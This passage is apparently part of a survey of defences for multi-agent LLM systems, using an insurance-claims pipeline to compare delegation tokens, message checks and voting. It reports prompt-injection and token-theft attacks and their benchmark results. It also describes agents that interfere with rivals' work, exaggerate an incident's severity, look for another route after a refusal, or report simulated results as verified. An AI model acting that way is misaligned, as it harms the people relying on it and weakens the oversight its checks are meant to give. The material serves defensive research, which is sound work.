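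Each token also names its holder, and the broker accepts it only from a program that can prove that identity, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. In one test, Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's identity as well, and the stolen token worked. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the system verifies which program is calling.

A short lifetime limits how long anyone can misuse a token, and revoking the token can end the misuse sooner. If the handler cancels the claim at 09:11, the broker invalidates the orchestrator's token and every token derived from it, including the helper's. Otherwise, an agent waiting in a queue could later carry out a cancelled task.

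The broker uses no language model. At every tool call, it checks the token's signature, holder, expiry time and limits, and whether anyone has revoked the token or one of its parents.

This chain would also stop the payment caused by the misread zero. The orchestrator would ask for a token to pay $83,000, and the broker would refuse because the handler's limit was $10,000. The limit helps because the handler set it before any agent read the quote. The orchestrator is still the most dangerous agent for an attacker to hijack, since the attacker could use everything its token permits.

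### Macaroons and token exchange

Two older technologies provide most of what such a chain needs. The first is the macaroon, a token that any holder can restrict further but no holder can widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a code that nobody can produce without the key. A bank interface with a secret key *K* could issue a payment macaroon, and each added condition would produce a new signature:

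*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "claim = 5127")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ 10,000")

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "amount ≤ 7,400")

The payment agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and the last signature, *s*₃. It could add a fourth condition by using *s*₃ as the key, but to remove the third it would need *s*₂, which it cannot compute from *s*₃. Adding "amount ≤ 50,000" would not give it more authority, because a request must satisfy every condition. When the agent orders a transfer, the bank interface recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₃.

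An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the service that issued it. But only that service can check the macaroon, since the check requires *K*. A macaroon is also a bearer credential unless one of its conditions restricts who may use it.

The second technology is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. A program sends its token to an authorisation server and gets back another, which may carry fewer permissions. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user to the receiving service, from delegation, where it names both the user and the program acting for them. When delegation passes through several programs, the token can also list every earlier one.

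The standard allows the new token to carry less authority than the original but does not guarantee that it will. Services must ignore the earlier programs in the list when deciding on access, and revoking the first token does not automatically revoke the token exchanged for it. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft for a further standard, that existing specifications still have no consistent way to represent these delegation chains across different kinds of token.

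Dantuluri and Sundi combined the two ideas. Their broker signs tokens in the style of macaroons and issues every new token itself. It blocked all four of the original attacks and 11 more aimed at its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held a bearer credential. A check took about 2.6 microseconds.

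The figure of 1.5 is weak evidence about real systems, because the simulation used a synthetic environment and no language model, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks it delegated. The more useful finding is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow with the number of tools in the system. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, but they tested a separate program of about 160 lines.

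### Limits on calls, purposes and trust

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies a similar check to a live model. Each token has a call budget, an expiry time and a declared purpose. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance, and the payee must appear in a trusted source such as the user's request. When an agent delegates, the new token covers the same action and resource. Its call budget and lifetime can't exceed those of the original token, and it must allow fewer further handoffs.

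They tested this on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, no protection | Successful attacks, *AGENTCAP* | Drop in task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
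| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

*AGENTCAP* seems to reduce task success much less than CaMeL does. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, task success under attack was 74.9% with *AGENTCAP* and 73.6% without it, whereas CaMeL nearly halved task success in Zhang and Lu's tests. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each set of tasks after reading the tool and task descriptions, and a company can't foresee its agents' tasks that precisely. They also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Both benchmarks use single agents, so the evidence on delegation comes from a few separate scenarios, in which *AGENTCAP* rejected all nine attempts to extend or reuse delegated authority.

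As with CaMeL's policies, the insurer could apply this origin check to the payee but not to the amount. The token limits the number of payments but has no field for their size.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting what agents do with data through grants that specify the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of further handoffs. A delegated grant can narrow these permissions but never add to them, and revoking a grant disables every grant derived from it. For example, an orchestrator that may summarise a confidential contract can give a formatting agent permission to return text to the user, but not to send it to an outside address.

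The system blocked all 45 scripted violations and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Each violation broke one of the system's rules, so this result mainly confirms that the code enforces them. A harder test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in conversations where agents could retry after a refusal. Secret data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without protection and in 9 with it, and the agents completed every legitimate task. All nine leaks came from code reviews, where the agent was supposed to post its comments in public.

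A plain list of permitted destinations would have prevented many of the same leaks. In a test with scripted agents, 20% of attacked workflows leaked with either such a list or *DelegateGuard*. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after someone had cancelled its task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. *DelegateGuard* blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

Trust-Gated Capability Control, the proposal by Nipu and colleagues that scores several qualities of an agent separately, changes permissions while the agent works. After each step, it updates the scores and withdraws a permission if the combined score, or a score that the permission specifically requires, is too low. Failures count more than successes. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times, its score settles at

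*T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13.

The evaluation was a numerical simulation of one agent. After 80 steps, the agent's factual reliability dropped from about 90% to 30% while it remained cooperative, and the system withdrew its access an average of 3.1 steps later. The settings may partly explain that speed. Under the published update rule, three steps would lower the factual score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the combined score was probably close to the cut-off of 0.55 before the drop. An honest agent might then lose access after a short run of bad luck. In the claims system, three steps could also be too slow, because one transfer is enough to lose the money.

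*AGENTCAP* has a simpler version of the same idea. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score for each refused or abnormal action. It loses the right to change anything after two such actions in a row and all its authority after three.

### Someone has to set the limits

These systems enforce whatever limits people give them. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded with the same enforcement code. Some attacks got past *AGENTCAP* by using arguments the policy did not protect or fields nobody had marked as untrusted.

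Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that organisations cannot restrict permissions to single tasks at scale, because assignments change hourly and nobody rewrites access rules for every ticket. This is a fair description of permissions that administrators manage by hand, but one of the paper's own defences checks each action against a list of current assignments without adding model calls or delay. Once such a list exists, issuing access tokens limited to one task is easy. Keeping the list correct is harder, especially when two agents share a job or the work changes halfway through.

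### A permitted action can still be wrong

Suppose the reading agent misreads the roofer's $8,400 as $9,400. The estimating agent subtracts the $1,000 deductible, the decision agent approves the claim, and the orchestrator requests a token to pay $8,400, which is below the handler's limit. The payment agent then makes one transfer, for the right claim and to the right account, before the token expires. Every check passes, but the claimant receives $1,000 too much.

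Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this point for leaks. If a monitor checks properties such as a message's sender, purpose and destination but not its content, it cannot block a review comment containing a secret without also blocking a harmless one. A payment limit has the same weakness, because nothing in the token distinguishes a correct $7,400 payment from an incorrect $8,400 one.

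Kanchi measured how much harm agents still do when they stay within their authority. In a simulated security team, two agents each had one incident to resolve and competed for a single place in a queue. Both could technically change either incident. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 24 runs, with 14 missed deadlines. Checking actions against the list of assignments eliminated the interference and the missed deadlines for both models.

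An agent could also stay within its authority and jump the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. This happened in three of the 120 runs with the assignment check and in two runs where a second model reviewed each action. In one of those two, the other agent missed its deadline. The numbers are small, and Kanchi designed the situation to tempt the agents by rewarding them for beating each other. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with another agent's work in 100 runs without protection, but this doesn't show how often they would misreport their own incidents.

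### What purpose limits and human approval add

A purpose limit helps stop an agent from using a legitimate permission for something unrelated to its task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a recipe assistant that uses its database access to look up medical records. In the claims system, an agent could not use a token issued to settle claim 5127 to pay another claim or refund a premium. But software can enforce a purpose only if it can tell which actions serve it. *AGENTCAP* has the model declare its purpose and checks that the policy allows that purpose, so a hijacked agent can pass the check by declaring an acceptable one. A purpose limit also would not stop an overpayment on claim 5127, because the payment serves the purpose of settling that claim.

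A person who sees the quote could catch the overpayment. How often people catch such problems depends partly on what the approval screen shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. In one example, an agent asked for permission to send an approved auditor a file of raw invoices, although the user had allowed only totals.

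| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

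Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect may have been due to chance, and reviewers who saw that statement still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare and reviewers get used to approving. The software that traced where each file came from worked better as an automatic gate. It cut unsafe actions by a small Llama model from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. But it only compares the origin of data with the user's instructions, so it would not detect a misread digit.

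Incident reports support the earlier warning about tired reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing a command may not stop them either.

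If the insurer requires staff approval only for large payments, say above $5,000, a macaroon can enforce this with a condition that requires fresh proof from an approval service. A hijacked payment agent could not remove the condition. The $8,400 payment would then go to a person who could compare it with the quote, but a $3,400 payment based on a misread $2,400 quote would still go through without anyone seeing it.

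## Can checks on messages stop a false claim?

A limit on authority cannot catch a wrong amount that stays below the limit. To stop a misread quote, something has to examine what a message claims before the next agent uses it. Designers have roughly five ways of doing this, listed here from cheap to costly as they would apply to the insurance example:

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
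|---|---|---|
| Required fields and types | A missing amount, or words where a number belongs | Any wrong value in the right format |
| Range and consistency rules | A roof at $84,000, or a total that differs from the sum of its items | A wrong value that is plausible and fits the rest of the record |
| Comparison with the original evidence | A digit that differs from the scanned quote | A forged quote |
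| A separate verifying agent | A conclusion that does not follow from the record | Mistakes that the verifier also makes |
| A final check against the user's whole task | A correct answer to the wrong question | A violated requirement that the check does not include |

### Required fields

Checking fields adds almost no overhead, but it does little to keep the content correct. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents invented office tasks, such as granting access rights or approving payments. An orchestrator passed the user's requirements to two workers, and a third agent combined their proposals into a decision. With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the decision broke a requirement in 30 of 48 tasks (62.5%) when the orchestrator wrote free text, and in 27 (56.2%) when it used a separate field for each requirement.

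A message can also keep its format while its meaning weakens. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found this in handoffs that shortened a firm restriction without changing the fields. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that forcing a model into a format can produce more answers that are valid in form but wrong in value. In *AgentAsk* (2025), missing information made up 29.1% of 824 annotated handoff errors. A required field does not detect the other three types: corrupted intermediate results (36.8%), unclear references (27.3%) and work that did not suit the receiving agent (6.8%).

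*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) seems to show a much larger benefit. In the study, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in turn to answer multiple-choice questions, using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With structured handoffs, the accuracy of three Claude agents on programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

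The handoffs can't explain most of that gain. The planner goes first and receives nothing from another agent, yet Claude was right 96.1% of the time as planner, compared with 53.5% when it answered the same questions alone. The difference probably comes from the prompt or the answer format. On logic questions, where Claude did about equally well as planner and alone, structured handoffs changed the accuracy of most combinations by less than four percentage points.

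Fields are still worth having, because ordinary code can compare an amount with something else only if it knows where the amount is.

### Rules about values

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested code that checks each handoff between agents against written rules, such as payout limits and permitted discounts. The study ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, all with Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in many of the trials. In an insurance workflow, one agent passed on a payout of €1,310 when the correct amount was €810, and the code stopped it before payment.

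That rule worked because the contract contained the expected payout. The claims system has no such figure for a storm-damaged roof, and a ceiling on roof claims would miss small misreadings, just as a payment limit does. An arithmetic check helps more: if the reading agent records every item on the quote as well as the total, the items won't add up to a total with a misread digit. In Elina's sales workflow, a rule of this kind stopped eight runs because of errors nobody had planted.

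The rules also stopped a lot of correct work. Elina read the records of all 94 halts and found that 35 were false alarms. Most of these (22) happened because the system had stored failures from earlier trials and switched to its strictest checks, which missed source information the agents had supplied. In eight cases the system rejected an answer that was correctly empty, such as the allergy list of a patient with no allergies. In four it halted because there was no payout, although the agents had correctly refused the claim.

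If a false alarm counts as failed work, the teams did worse with the rules than without them in four of the six workflows. Elina, whose company develops Maat, first reported gains in all six because some of the scoring credited halts even when nothing was wrong. The company has since fixed the faulty rules but has tested the fixes only on recorded runs. New rules should therefore start by logging what they would have blocked, which Maat also allows.

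### Comparing each claim with evidence

Rules suit amounts, identities and dates. They are little use against a sentence such as "the sales data has moved to a new server", the outdated notice that misled the software team in an earlier example. For claims like this, Xie and colleagues built a filter that intercepts every message between agents and leaves the team's layout unchanged. It works as follows:

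1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into single claims that can each be true or false.
2. A much smaller model compares each claim with a list of confirmed claims. It labels the claim supported if it follows from a confirmed one, contradicted if it conflicts with one, and uncertain otherwise.
3. A policy determines what happens to uncertain claims. The fast mode lets them through with a warning tag. The balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, and the strict mode verifies all of them. To verify a claim, GPT-4o-mini judges it against a knowledge base, after which the claim becomes confirmed or contradicted, or stays uncertain.
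4. If any claim is contradicted, the filter blocks the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the filter removes the contradicted claims and marks those still uncertain as high-risk.
5. If no contradicted claims remain, the filter releases the message and adds the supported claims to the confirmed list.

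The filter also records where each claim came from and which other claims it depends on, so that staff can trace an error afterwards.

In the claims system, "the loss is $84,000" would start out uncertain, because no confirmed claim mentions the size of the loss. The fast mode would pass it on with a tag. The strict mode could catch it only if the knowledge base included the roofer's quote.

A false claim on the confirmed list would do more harm than one passed on with a tag, because the filter would treat any later correction as a contradiction and send it back. Xie and colleagues chose the small comparison model partly for this reason. On a small set of claims labelled by people, that model marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

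They tested the filter with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. In each they inserted a false claim, either plainly or disguised as company policy or as an urgent security fix. These are the averages:

| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
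| Filter, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The paper's abstract reports protection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the fast mode's average, and some settings fell well below it. On LangGraph, the fast mode blocked only 58.3% of the claims disguised as company policy, while the strict mode blocked 85.0%. All three modes blocked 76.7% of the claims disguised as a security fix, so the extra verification made no difference there. The averages also include the plain claims, which seldom reached the final product even without a defence. For the disguised claims alone, the three modes average about 86%, 90% and 93%.

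AGrail and the control-flow guard prevented infection mainly by keeping the system from producing usable results. AGrail replaces a whole suspicious message with a placeholder, so the next agent loses the correct parts too. The control-flow guard checks which agent may pass work to which, but not the claims in the messages. On LangGraph, each kept the false policy claim out of 90% of the final products, but none of those products was usable. Xie and colleagues adapted both rival defenses to this test themselves, and the original developers might have got better results. They also built the knowledge base for their own filter, and their attackers did not adapt to that filter. A company whose reference data has gaps should expect a weaker result.

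### Detection without the power to stop

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict mode to see which ones mattered. Without any defence, 2.2% of the final products were free of the false claim. This rose only to 3.1% when the filter still checked claims but no longer blocked or returned messages, although this version used 34,991 tokens per run, almost five times as many as an unprotected team. Removing only the checks gave 14.4%. Removing only the split into single claims gave 40.0%, but results varied greatly between runs.

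Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of agent teams and found a similar gap between noticing an error and correcting it. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

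An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents changed course in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, including some runs where no one had flagged a problem. None of these changes fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and chose a different next step, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so a team that noticed its error and corrected it in time would usually not appear in the sample. They were therefore almost certain to find that no response worked, and we can infer little from this about how often detection helps in general. The unused evidence is more informative because it shows that many of these failures did not result from a lack of information. Claude annotated the runs, and no person has yet checked a sample of its labels.

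Claude also judged which protections could have addressed each error. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have helped in 74% of the runs, fixing the task's requirements at the start in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside environment before acting on them in 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with these protections in place, so the figures are upper estimates of their effect. Pitre and colleagues also recommend verifying the evidence before a team settles on an answer.

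Both studies suggest that a check needs evidence from outside the message it is checking and the power to hold that message back. In the claims system, even a checker that reads the scan achieves little if it can only add a note to the file, because the payment agent may ignore the note.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

Many designers leave the checking to the next agent in line. Barrak's pipeline was a favourable case for this, because the executor and the critic both saw the original question and could replace the answer. Across all combinations, the planner got 901 of 5,384 questions wrong, and roughly 690 of the final answers were wrong. The later agents corrected some errors and introduced others, for a net reduction of less than a quarter.

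Barrak reports lower repair rates, between 1.3% and 10.0% depending on the model and its role. These appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that the previous agent had answered correctly, so they understate how often agents fixed the errors they received.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. On the logic questions, a team of three GPT-4o agents finished with 28.6% of its answers wrong, the same error rate as its planner. On a set of school and university exam questions, GPT-4o got 40.5% wrong as planner, and a Claude executor and a Gemini critic reduced this to 9.1%. But Gemini alone got only 7.6% of those questions wrong. The later agents seem to have helped mostly by being better at the task, in which case Gemini could have answered the questions alone. The structured pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the slower ones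 took 20 to 25 seconds per question.

When a requirement is precise enough for code to test, code checks it better than a language model does. Chen and colleagues gave a language model and a short program the same list of user requirements and the same 61 decisions, each of which broke at least one requirement. The program flagged 78.7% of them and the model 59.0%. On a set of 28 correct decisions, the model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the program's. A verifying agent is more useful for questions that nobody can turn into a rule, such as whether the photographs show storm damage or ordinary wear, though it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

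### Checking the result against the whole task

Some errors escape every check between two agents. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the managing agent had given its team a garbled or different task. The agents' messages could then agree with one another and with every source while the team answered the wrong question. To find such an error, a check has to compare the team's task with the user's original request.

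Chen and colleagues built a check of this kind. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a rule that code can test, such as a maximum for the sum of two payments. The program discards any requirement whose quotation does not appear in the request, then tests the final decision against every remaining rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the program allows one attempt at repair and blocks the decision if that fails.

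With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the share of tasks with a broken requirement fell from 56.2% with structured messages alone to 14.6% when the program also signed the list to protect it from changes. The share of correct decisions stayed at 43.8%, and with the signed list the system refused to decide in about 40% of tasks. This is still an improvement for an insurer, because staff can take over a claim the system refused to decide more easily than they can recover a wrong payment.

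The remaining violations came from errors in the lists of requirements. The orchestrator captured the most important requirement correctly in only 80.9% of the lists. When the researchers supplied perfect lists, no decision broke a requirement. A better model may gain nothing from the procedure. With gpt-oss-20b, the decision broke a requirement in one of 36 tasks with structured messages alone and in four with the signed list.

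The list is also an obvious target for an attacker. When the researchers altered an unsigned list on its way to the other agents, Qwen3-8B's team broke a requirement in 79.2% of tasks, because the program enforced the altered rule. With a signed list this never happened, because the program detected the change and stopped. But a signature doesn't help if the list is already wrong when the program signs it. One malicious line added before signing raised the violation rate from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b, another small model. An additional check on the list blocked all of these attacks, which followed fixed templates known to the researchers, but it also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model.

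An insurer can avoid much of this problem because its requirements hardly change from one claim to the next. Staff can write the rules once, before any agent has read an upload, and the program can apply them to every payment before the money leaves the account. One rule should require a fresh reading of the amount from the scanned quote.

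## Do extra agents and voting protect against failure?

A fresh reading of the quote catches a misread digit only if the new reader doesn't misread it as well. Suppose the insurer has three agents read every quote, and an ordinary program accepts the amount that at least two of them report. If each agent misreads 10% of quotes and their errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is

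3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The majority is therefore wrong on at most 2.8% of quotes. The true figure may be lower, because two agents that make different mistakes don't form a majority, and the program can then send the quote to staff.

Suppose that a faulty scanner causes half of these errors by making all three agents misread the same 5% of quotes. Each agent's error rate stays at 10% if it also independently misreads about 5.3% of the remaining quotes. The majority gets about 0.8% of those remaining quotes wrong, so its total error rate is 5% + 0.95 × 0.8% ≈ 5.8%. Adding more agents cannot bring this below 5%.

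Agents can also fail together when nothing has broken. Suppose one scan in ten is smudged, and each agent misreads 5% of the clean scans and 55% of the smudged ones. The average is again 10%, and on any given scan the agents err independently. These are the shares of quotes on which most agents are wrong:

| Agents voting | Independent errors | Half the errors from a shared cause | Errors concentrated on smudged scans |
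|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

In the last column, nine agents do slightly worse than five. Each agent is wrong about smudged scans more than half the time, so adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

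In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programmers did not communicate, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from a few geometric calculations.

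Eckhardt and Lee had explained in theory why this should happen: some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to pairs of AI systems. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the chances that two agents err on input *x*. If the agents work separately, the chance that both err is

P(both wrong) = E[*a*(*x*)] × E[*b*(*x*)] + Cov(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)).

The first term is the product of the two agents' average error rates, which is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both. In the smudged-scan example, two of the agents are both wrong on 1% + 2.25% = 3.25% of quotes, more than three times the 1% expected under independence, even though neither sees the other's answer.

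In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They used five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

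Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Much of this two-thirds reduction comes from one very bad version with 10,469 failures, which any two sound versions outvote. Without it, single versions average about 173 failures.

Nearly all the failures that remained after voting came from one mistake. Part of the task was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake caused failures on 419 inputs, and the published averages are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions having made it. Using different products did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of versions from different products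 in which both had failures, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using only the best coding agent would have worked better than voting, but that would have required knowing beforehand which agent was best.

A broader study found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The programs failed together even more often on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed.

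The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Ron and colleagues counted the failures that voting removed, while Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain with the ideal of independent failures. If failures had been independent, the average group of three in the first study would have failed on less than one input in a million, so its 131 failures are also far from that ideal. Voting removes mistakes that only one version makes and keeps those that most versions share. How much it helps depends on the mix of the two, and one very unreliable program can make voting look highly effective.

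When a question has many possible answers, voting has an extra safeguard, because agents that are wrong in different ways don't form a majority. Shared mistakes weaken this safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture.

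Even a large group of models can all fail on the same questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of about 12,000 exam questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such questions, even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimity against the key was usually a sign that the key needed checking.

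### What mixing models buys

Mixing models makes their errors less alike, but the final error rate may barely change. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of programs from a single model achieved 24% to 27% of the gain expected if their errors were independent, compared with 44% for mixed groups. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable, at 0.92 for three programs and 0.94 for five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for mixed groups. Strong models probably supplied more of the programs that passed the initial tests, so single-model groups more often came from a strong model.

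Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined the case in which one model checks another. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that happens with probability

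*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

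By the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, at the original correlation, reduces it to 6.3%. An insurer choosing a second reader should therefore look first at its accuracy and then at its developer. Adding many more readers is a poor substitute for accuracy or a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

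Ghanem argues that ordinary analysis programs and mathematical proofs can provide more independence than another language model, for the types of error they cover. Ghanem also proposes a way to measure a checker's independence. Testers give the checker errors made by the agent it will check, along with errors they planted separately, and compare the share it misses of each. If it misses 30% of the agent's own errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. Ghanem offers no measurements, but an insurer would need only a set of known errors to run the test and find out whether its second reader is worth the money.

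### How many faulty agents can a group tolerate?

All this assumes that a reliable program counts the votes. If up to *f* agents may give any answer, the program needs 2*f* + 1 agents so that the sound ones outnumber the faulty ones, and the sound ones must also be right. The requirement is stricter if the agents have no trusted counter and must reach agreement by sending one another messages.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that this takes at least

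*n* = 3*f* + 1

agents. Suppose an orchestrator tells two agents whether to approve a claim, and the two then compare what they heard. The first heard "approve", but the second reports having heard "refuse". Either the orchestrator sent conflicting orders or the second agent is misreporting, and the first agent can't tell which. With a third recipient, each agent can follow the majority of the reports, and a single faulty agent can no longer split the others. Four agents can therefore tolerate one fault, and seven can tolerate two.

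The bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that each receiver knows who sent them, and that it can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that messages are unsigned, so a faulty agent can lie about what another agent told it. Signed messages remove the one-third limit. The theorem guarantees only that the sound agents settle on the same order, and that they follow the orchestrator if it is sound, so they can still all agree on a wrong amount.

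In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the non-faulty agents had to settle on one of their own starting numbers within 50 rounds. With no faulty agents, they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, and so did agents warned about possible saboteurs, even when there were none.

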